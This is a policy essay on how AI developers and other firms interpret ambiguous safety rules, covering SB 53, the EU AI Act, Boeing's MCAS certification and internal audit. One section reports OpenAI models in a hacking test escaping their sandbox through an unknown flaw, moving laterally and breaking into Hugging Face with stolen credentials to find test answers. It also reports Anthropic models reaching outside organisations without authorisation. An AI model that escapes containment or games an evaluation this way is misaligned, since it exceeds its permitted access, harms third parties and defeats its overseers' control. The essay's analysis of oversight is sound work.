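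Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* to study whether deference affected who won. Employees won at least part of their case in 43 percent of the opinions. Employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge deferred, even after accounting for the type of claim, the year and the employee's characteristics. The effect was larger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

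On average in their data, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion and examined another 0.42, finding 0.22 adequate and 0.20 inadequate. They therefore accepted roughly half of the structures without examining them, and nearly half of those they examined were inadequate. Judges may have looked hardest at the most suspicious structures, so the failure rate for the rest could be lower.

These studies can't establish that deference caused employers to win. A judge who had already decided for the employer might mention its grievance procedure as an extra reason. The researchers did not measure whether judges were right about the structures, and a judge who trusts a good procedure without checking it still reaches the correct result. The sample leaves out disputes that never produced a judicial opinion. Krieger and colleagues think this makes their estimates too low, because some employees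 may not sue after a lawyer tells them the company's procedure has weakened their case.

A more basic objection is that some of these structures work. In a 2006 study, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the workforces of 708 private workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did little to bring women and minorities into management. Affirmative action plans, committees and dedicated staff did more, and employers that had made somebody responsible also got better results from their other programmes. Agreements with the federal government that contained hiring goals and timetables helped too. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, a 2019 review of Edelman's book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. These results suggest that one condition is that somebody has to answer for a measurable outcome.

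By that standard, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is more promising than a general commitment to good governance, because a named post carries the responsibility. But the RSO also helps judge the outcome, which is easier to redefine than the number of women an employer has promoted.

The first three stages are already visible in AI. Developers have created advisory groups, safety officers and system cards. Lawyers treat some of these as compliance, and legislators have borrowed from company frameworks. No court has yet ruled on whether a developer complied with SB 53. When one does, it may have to decide whether a company tested a model well enough, which is about as hard to observe as an employer's intent. A judge who cannot assess a biology evaluation might rely on an expert committee's approval of it.

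### New York employers decided whether the hiring law applied

Companies can also settle what a law means without a court if they decide whether it covers them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to obtain an independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city defines this narrowly in its rules, which require that the tool's score be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

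An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to explain that conclusion to the city or the applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. The title refers to the researchers' inability to tell whether an employer with no audit on its website was breaking the law, did not use such tools, or had decided that its tool fell outside the definition.

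The city did little to find out which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know what software rejected them.

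A frontier developer has less room to exempt itself from SB 53 altogether, because the law's main thresholds are set by computing power and revenue. It has more room to decide that an update is not "substantial" or that an event was not a reportable incident. In those cases California faces the same difficulty as New York, because the absence of a report doesn't show whether one was required.

### Who can enforce SB 53

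A large developer can be fined under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code if it does not publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, does not report an incident, or does not comply with its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The section does not define what counts as a single violation, so a framework breach that affected three models might count once or three times.

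Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Outside groups such as the Midas Project, which has accused OpenAI of several breaches, can publish complaints but cannot sue under this section of the law. The Attorney General decides which readings to challenge, and a judge rules on each challenge. If the Attorney General does nothing, the company's reading stands even though no official has approved it.

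Outsiders may not learn which readings California has tolerated. Developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models, but these summaries are confidential, according to a California legislative analysis. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Another developer could read such a report and still not know whether an event like its own had counted as a critical safety incident.

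The same analysis describes how amendments weakened enforcement, including by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Another amendment created the law's good-faith protection. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, this protection limits the ban on false or misleading statements. It does not cover failures to follow a framework. If a company announces that it has complied with its framework and a court later finds that it misread a clause, the protection could excuse the announcement but would not excuse the missing safeguard. The court might still treat a reasonable mistake as a minor violation that deserves a small fine.

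Courts have treated honest misreadings differently under other laws. In 2007, in *Safeco v. Burr*, the US Supreme Court held that an insurer had not recklessly broken a credit reporting law, because its reading, though wrong, was "not objectively unreasonable". In 2023 the same court ruled in a case against the supermarket chain SuperValu under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly overcharge the government. It held that whether the company acted knowingly depended on what it believed at the time, so a plausible reading that its lawyers found later was no defence.

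SB 53 does not require the state to prove any particular state of mind when a company breaks its framework, so neither ruling applies directly, but both could influence how severe a judge considers a violation. Under the first ruling's approach, OpenAI could defend its reading of the misalignment clause for GPT-5.3-Codex by pointing to the text. Under the second, a judge would ask whether anyone at OpenAI had held that reading before the model was nearly ready.

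### Reading unclear text against the company that wrote it

Contract law has a rule for unclear text, often called *contra proferentem*. Under California's Civil Code, if other methods of interpretation leave a contract uncertain, courts should read it against the party who caused the uncertainty. Judges use the rule most readily against insurers, who write policies that customers cannot negotiate.

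There is a good case for applying the same rule to safety frameworks. The company chose every word, could easily have fixed an ambiguity, and is the party most likely to benefit from unclear wording. The rule would also give its lawyers a reason to look for ambiguities before a launch. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to meet the stricter reading of its misalignment clause unless it amended the clause first.

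A safety framework is not a contract, so the rule that ambiguous contract terms are read against the drafter may not apply. Nobody bargained for the framework, and the state is seeking to punish the company, whereas a policyholder who invokes the rule is trying to collect a payment. When a law imposes penalties, courts often resolve real doubt about its meaning in favor of the accused. Even in contract law the rule is a last resort, so a judge would first consider the document's structure and purpose, where OpenAI had some arguments.

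The rule could also reward vague drafting. When a clause has two definite readings, the court can choose the stricter one, but the rule has much less effect on a promise to take "appropriate measures", which has no definite strict reading. A company that wrote detailed commitments and made one mistake would be worse off than a company that had promised almost nothing. SB 53 limits this by requiring frameworks to cover ten subjects, but a company can cover a subject vaguely.

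Consumer protection law reaches a similar result in a way that seems better suited to public safety promises. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy on deception, a seller whose claim has two meanings for reasonable consumers is liable if one of them is false. The test is how the audience understood the claim, so what the seller privately meant matters little. If a company tells the public that it tests its models in secure environments, the relevant meaning would be the one customers reasonably took from that statement.

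### The defence of fair notice

A company accused of misreading a vague rule can reply that the government never made the rule clear enough to punish anyone for breaking it. This defence, called fair notice, comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

In 1995, the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled a $25,000 fine that the Environmental Protection Agency had imposed on General Electric over how it disposed of toxic chemicals. The agency's own staff had read the regulations in different ways. The court accepted the agency's reading but cancelled the fine because the company could not have known of that reading from the text.

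The hotel company Wyndham failed with a similar argument in 2015. Hackers had broken into its systems three times and stolen payment card details for more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that its poor security was an "unfair" practice. Wyndham said it could not have known what level of security the law required. The appeals court replied that the company needed only to know that its conduct might fall within the statute. It said Wyndham should have realised, by the second attack at the latest, that a court could find its security inadequate.

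A developer would have a fairly good fair-notice defence if California fined it for misjudging whether a model could "materially contribute" to mass harm, because the legislature chose that phrase without saying how much contribution is material. The defence is much weaker if the company wrote the unclear words itself. OpenAI cannot easily claim that the state failed to warn it what OpenAI's own framework meant, particularly when it noticed the ambiguity before the release and mentioned it in the system card.

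A court could combine the two ideas, as the judges did for General Electric, by adopting the stricter reading of a framework for the future and imposing little or no penalty for past conduct. This seems the fairest result for a first dispute over a truly ambiguous clause. It would be hard to justify a second time, because the company would then know how a court reads the clause.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion escaped SB 53's reporting rules

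In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what followed, based on OpenAI's account. The models were in a sandbox whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, using stolen credentials among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to the test.

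SB 53 reportedly did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion to the state. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, the theft of model weights and a loss of control, count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing suggests that the intrusion came close to the law's thresholds. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, so a court would have trouble treating the omission as an accident.

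The fourth category is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception of the developer, and the models "were not told to leave the building", as KQED puts it. The state would also have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and did not just exploit a technical flaw.

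Summaries of the law do not settle the point either. ZwillGen describes a critical safety incident as behaviour that "results in or materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control, so the intrusion might well have been reportable under that description. But the description is broader than the statute, and an employee who relied on it would report more than the law requires, though that is safer than reporting too little.

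OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily and then asked the legislature to close the gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition covers what a model could do to a third party, whether or not any injury occurs, and would leave a company less to interpret after an attack. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as warning that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura also thought the protections might be needed.

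### California sued under older laws

The state could act without a reporting violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the intrusion in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

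The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The California Attorney General says that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

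One allegation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control. Under SB 53, the state would have to identify a duty in OpenAI's framework and prove that OpenAI breached it. In a deception claim, the state can use the policies as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. That claim depends on what the public would have understood, so it helps OpenAI less to show that a clause in its framework has a second defensible reading.

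A company has even less control over the interpretation under nuisance law. A public nuisance is, roughly, a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as public health or safety. A judge would decide what was reasonable, and OpenAI's own definition of acceptable risk would be only one piece of evidence. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That statement creates no duty by itself, but the state could cite it as a description of what a responsible developer does.

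California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million because it made so many such communications in marketing its pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants an order that would force OpenAI to change its practices and, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), to give up profits from the practices the state considers risky. OpenAI's fair-notice defence would be weaker against an order that governs only its future conduct.

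OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took misalignment seriously and had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour.

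The point about other labs has some merit, since Anthropic disclosed similar escapes. It might help OpenAI show that its precautions matched the industry's, but a common practice can still be unreasonable. The list of reports and frameworks is the kind of evidence that judges in the employment cases often accepted without checking. Most of it dates from after the attack, so it provides little evidence of whether the earlier controls worked. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which could reveal who at OpenAI decided that the sandbox was good enough.

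### The EU's research exemption

The European Commission is looking at the same intrusion, along with incidents in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In these requests, the Office asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

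The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the two companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or up to $300 million for a company that sells $10 billion a year.

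The main legal dispute is about the AI Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not, since both incidents happened during tests. Their reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, and the exemption's obvious purpose is to let developers study a model before the rules for finished products apply.

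One possible reply from the Commission is that the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe at the time of the test, the exemption may not protect tests of that model, though it could still protect tests of the unreleased model. California's complaint refers to "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI might argue that the tested version was a different model from the one on sale.

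Another reply is that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the models did reach the real world. But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An accidental escape is not that kind of trial, which weakens the argument. Still, it would be odd if a company that asked permission to test in the outside world had to follow the Act while a company whose model got there by accident did not.

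A third possibility is that internal use brings a model within the Act. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally, and that Article 2(8) seems to confirm this. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines include a model's use in certain internal processes among their examples of placing it on the market. This argument would be stronger if OpenAI's staff were already using the unreleased model for ordinary work than if they were only testing it.

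The Commission's best argument probably rests on Article 55 of the Act, which avoids the question of when testing ends. The article requires the provider of a high-risk general-purpose model to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic already owed this duty because both had such models on the market. The Commission would then examine whether each company's risk assessment had covered the danger of an escape, and the escape would be evidence that it hadn't. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a similar theory, a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that the exemption would then mean very little, because almost any research failure also shows that someone misjudged a risk.

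The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A ruling could take years. Until then, a developer that treats its tests as exempt is relying on its own lawyers' reading, which the Commission has not publicly accepted or rejected.

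## Arrangements that separate interpretation from the pressure to ship

A court may take years to rule on a disputed safety requirement, so arrangements inside the company or close to it have to provide most of the protection against interpretations that suit the company. AI companies adopted some of these arrangements too recently for anyone to know how well they work, but commercial aviation has used versions of most of them for decades. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of what happens to such arrangements when a manufacturer is in a hurry.

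### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before US airlines can fly it, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. US law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who were paid by Boeing but answered to the FAA for their certification work. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let Boeing choose the engineers and have its own managers supervise them. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this authorization, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

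Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes one sensor gave a false reading, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had to decide whether MCAS was a new function. If it was, the FAA would probably examine it more closely and might require pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, according to minutes described in a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

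A similar question arose about whether changes to the whole aircraft were "significant". A manufacturer can certify a changed aircraft by amending an old certificate, which for the 737 dated from 1967, and it can keep following some older safety standards where a change is not significant. The FAA formally decides what is significant and must consider each change together with all the earlier ones, but in practice it relied on Boeing's descriptions. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about this, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not.

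The House report also cites a November 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure. Neither finding proves that pressure changed a particular decision about MCAS.

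A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical of the system. It concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound overall, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Moving a decision to the regulator also does not guarantee that specialists' safety concerns will prevail. The House report describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables.

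An AI developer classifying a change is in much the same position as Boeing was. It knows its product far better than outsiders do, writes the description they rely on, and saves time and money if the change counts as minor. The term "substantially modified" in SB 53 gives a developer the same kind of choice that "significant" gave Boeing.

Aviation's formal checks carry over less well to AI. A developer does not need a certificate from California before it releases a model, so no state official has to accept its description first. Aviation standards are also more exact, because engineers should show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate that rate from the long service records of parts, but there is no comparable record for models that evade control. An aircraft programme lasts years, while a developer may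 update a model every few weeks.

### The three lines model and internal audit

If one team chooses how to read a safety requirement, applies that reading and certifies the result, nobody else is in a position to notice a mistake. The three lines model is a common remedy. In the first line, research and product managers run the business and manage the risks it creates. In the second, legal, compliance and other risk staff support and challenge those managers. In the third, internal auditors, who report to the board rather than senior management, check whether the whole system works.

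Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI companies and found no high-quality studies on whether it reduces risk. He did find that the model is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who had heard of it said their organisations followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better but still thin. One study surveyed 37 heads of audit at German multinationals and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did.

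In Schuett's version of the model, research and product managers are responsible for complying with the law, and risk staff help them. A company could therefore adopt all three lines and still let a product manager who wants to launch decide what "acceptable" means. To prevent that, it would have to explicitly give risk staff the authority to interpret requirements and have the auditors check that product teams followed those interpretations.

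Risk staff may also see only what product teams choose to show them, which is roughly what happened to the FAA with MCAS. Schuett repeats another old criticism, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Meta's chatbot standards, which three departments approved, may be an example.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that auditors could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. The benefit to directors seems the most relevant to interpretation. At OpenAI, a director had to ask for documents to learn that approvals were missing. An auditor could have routinely compared releases with approvals.

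Auditors can also fail. Schuett warns that they slow the company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that their benefit depends on whether individual auditors can spot bad practices. An auditor with a background in finance could confirm that a biology evaluation took place without noticing that it tested the wrong thing.

The EU Code of Practice asks signatories to assign an assurance role, such as a chief audit executive. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared this provision with the frameworks companies had published by September 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned audits mainly in connection with security, and Meta and xAI did not mention internal or external audit functions. The companies may have auditors their frameworks don't mention, and some have since replaced those frameworks.

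### An interpreter outside the product organisation

A more independent interpreter would have no responsibility for launches, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) also approves deployments. A board committee would appoint the interpreter and set their pay, and only the committee could dismiss them. Product staff could supply facts and argue for an interpretation but could not adopt one.

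Boeing's experience suggests that terms of employment matter more than reporting lines. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve new members of manufacturers' certification units and barred company supervisors from interfering with them. Boeing also reorganised its unit, and an expert panel reported in February 2024 that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Someone who interprets safety requirements at an AI company and holds valuable shares in it has a similar problem even with an ideal reporting line, because delaying a launch could reduce their wealth.

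Independence can also cut the interpreter off from information. Someone who never attends product meetings may hear about a doubtful clause only a week before launch, or not at all. A partial fix is to let any employee submit a question and to stop the product team from closing it.

### A dated log of readings

A public log of interpretations would prevent a company from announcing its reading on launch day, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Whenever the interpreter settled an ambiguous clause, the company would record the date, the possible readings, the chosen reading and the reasons for it, and publish the entry before releasing any model that depended on it. Later teams would have to follow a reasoned decision or argue against it, instead of just copying what the last team did.

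Aviation has a similar arrangement. When a certification project raises a question that the regulations don't clearly answer, the FAA can open an "issue paper", which records the question, the positions of the agency and the manufacturer, and how they resolve it. The FAA never opened one for the unusual way the MCAS software moved the tail. The international reviewers thought the FAA probably would have if its technical staff had fully understood the software, and that writing the paper would probably have revealed that the tail could overpower the pilots' controls. They made this judgement after the crashes, but they were specialists, and it is the best evidence available that written interpretation can catch a hazard.

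It also shows how a log fails. People record only the questions they notice or admit to, and Boeing's description of MCAS made it look as if there was no question.

Signatories of the EU Code already have to keep part of such a log privately. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must record key risk decisions and the justifications for their safety practices, keep the records for at least ten years and show them to the AI Office on request. They must also explain each change to their framework in a changelog. Anthropic publishes a changelog that gives reasons for changes to its scaling policy, but it can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so readers may get no notice. The changelog covers only amendments, and the RSO can decide what a requirement means without amending the policy.

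Lawyers will probably resist publishing more than this, because the state could learn from each entry which stricter reading the company had considered and rejected. They might agree to a log that left out legal advice and gave only the engineering reasons. The compromise would likely produce entries too bland to explain anything, and an auditor would have to watch for that.

### Following the stricter reading until someone independent rules

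A company could commit to following the stricter of two defensible readings until an independent body chose between them. The product team would then have a reason to raise ambiguities early, since an unresolved question would delay its launch. Aviation works this way in principle. The manufacturer has to show that its design complies, and it waits for its certificate until any doubt is resolved.

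Defaulting to the stricter reading can be worth its cost to society but not to the company. Suppose the stricter reading would delay a launch at a cost of $20 million. For society, the delay is worthwhile if the extra safeguard reduces the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 2 percentage points, since 2 percent of $1 billion is $20 million. A company whose only expected loss is a fine of at most $1 million under SB 53 would never choose the delay for financial reasons. The company would have to commit to the default before it knew which launch the rule would delay.

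The rule needs an independent body, and none currently exists for most AI requirements. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties ideally oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate, and suggests that auditors or standards bodies might do some of this sooner. In the meantime, a company could use a panel of outside experts, although it would be choosing and paying them.

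Sometimes no reading is stricter in every respect. A company that interprets its duty to publish risk assessments very strictly may reveal details that help an attacker, which would mean interpreting its duty to protect those details loosely. Defaulting to the stricter reading works best when one reading clearly requires everything the other does and more, as with OpenAI's misalignment clause.

### Asking the regulator first

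The simplest way to learn what a vague law means is to ask the agency that enforces it. US securities regulators, for example, sometimes answer a company's question with a letter saying that staff would not recommend enforcement if the company did what it described. If the agency publishes its answers, competitors get the same guidance, and no company gains an advantage by having the lawyer who interprets the law most leniently.

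California tried something similar in its 2018 privacy law, which originally let any business ask the Attorney General for an opinion on how to comply. Xavier Becerra, then the Attorney General, objected that his office would be giving free legal advice to companies it might later have to sue. The same conflict would arise under SB 53, where only the Attorney General can seek penalties. An advisory office with no enforcement role would avoid this conflict, but it would need staff who understand model evaluations.

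The value of guidance also depends on how the company words its question. If Boeing had asked the FAA whether "an addition to an existing system" needed special review, the FAA might well have said no, and Boeing could then have relied on that answer. An agency should therefore limit each answer to the facts the company gave and withdraw it if those facts were incomplete.

### Staff who report problems

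Engineers are often the first to see that a convenient reading doesn't fit the product. In 2015 a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the kind of failure that occurred in both crashes. The House report found that authorised engineers at Boeing knew about several safety problems and did not report them to the FAA. Since they also had an official duty to the regulator, they probably lacked a safe way to go around their managers.

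A better model from aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 and which has no equivalent in AI. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA does not employ or punish the people who report, so they have less to fear. The FAA also generally does not penalise an accidental violation that someone reports promptly.

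SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The channel and the law's specific protection against retaliation cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer or policy specialist who notices a bad reading of a requirement may fall outside that group, although California's general whistleblower law could still apply. An employee who disputes the company's reading of an ambiguous clause also has a harder case than one who reports a plain breach, because the company can answer that its reading was defensible.

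If Anthropic confirms a staff report of a policy violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute found no internal reporting or anti-retaliation mechanisms in the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, though both companies may have them elsewhere.

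David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, publicly criticized the company after resigning. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushes from launch to launch. He wants safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power, with layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

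OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests, which supports its claim that it can hold a model back.

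Few people were better placed than Robinson to see how the framework's wording became a published report. But the complaint in these accounts is about speed and culture, not any disputed clause. It is good evidence that the people who apply OpenAI's framework work under pressure to launch, but weaker evidence that the pressure changed how they interpreted it.

### Outside review and the White House Accord

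Since at least May 2025, Anthropic has promised to have a third party review, roughly once a year, whether it has followed the main procedural commitments in its scaling policy. Under the policy, the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". One review should have taken place by now, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the results, and none appear to be public. The nearest published equivalent is Anthropic's own account from October 2024 of the lapses in the policy's first year.

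A review like this can catch a missed deadline or a report that never reached the board, but it is much less likely to catch a narrow interpretation. If the RSO decides that a model does not "significantly exceed" earlier risks, and so requires no new analysis, a reviewer who accepts that decision will conclude that Anthropic fully complied.

The outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further, because reviewers must address a report's reasoning and anything they disagree with. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But they receive a report only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before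 the board and trust consider a report. It calls the practice an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for it.

More companies will soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed in December.

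| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

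The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company can also hire its auditor a month before it has the standards to audit. This could be useful if auditors point out ambiguous wording in the drafts. But each company sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor who only checks compliance with them would leave the company to decide what they mean. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it makes them binding, the interpretations that companies and auditors settle on this winter could become the starting point for the law.

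### Delay, formalism and reviewers who don't know enough

Delay is the most obvious drawback. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and published the system card for its next model in March. A 30-day outside review of each model would have taken up much of the time between those dates. Delay can also reduce safety, for instance if a repair to a faulty safeguard has to wait for an interpreter. A sensible process would let staff strengthen a safeguard immediately and require review only when they want to weaken or omit one.

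Formalism is harder to measure. Each arrangement produces documents, and a busy company can come to treat them as the goal, as happened with some privacy reviews at Google and Meta. A log of five difficult decisions with honest reasons would be worth more than a log with 200 entries, though the longer one looks more impressive. Anthropic's procedural review is especially vulnerable to this, since a company could follow every step and still use a poor test.

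The shortage of expertise may be the most serious of the three. The FAA had one person overseeing Boeing's unit for every 33 people in it, even though regulators had studied aviation for most of a century. Most people who understand frontier evaluations well work for the companies, used to work for them or hope to. A reviewer from outside that group may be more independent but easier to mislead. Companies could have a technical specialist judge the evidence and someone with no ties to the industry judge whether the requirement was interpreted honestly.

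### "Substantially modified", from question to audit

Suppose a developer updates its main model every month, and each update raises its score on a hacking test by 3 percent. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version". The developer's framework defines this as a version with "materially greater capability", but "materially" is as ambiguous as "substantially".

An engineer asks the interpreter whether the next update counts. The interpreter asks the legal department which readings are defensible and the safety researchers what the scores show, but does not ask product managers when they hope to launch. The lawyers offer two readings. Under the first, only a large new training run counts. Under the second, any meaningful rise in a dangerous capability counts. The interpreter chooses the second, broader reading because SB 53 is about risk and a model can become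 more dangerous without a large training run. The researchers suggest treating a rise of 10 percent as meaningful.

The company still has to decide what to compare each update with. If it uses the previous month's version, no update reaches the 10 percent threshold, even though ten 3 percent increases raise the score by 34 percent. If it uses the last version it reported on, the fourth update passes the threshold, because four such increases compound to about 12.6 percent. The FAA's rule about considering earlier changes together exists because small changes can add up this way, and the interpreter follows it.

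| Field | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which updates are "substantially modified" versions? |
| Readings considered | A large new training run; any meaningful rise in a dangerous capability |
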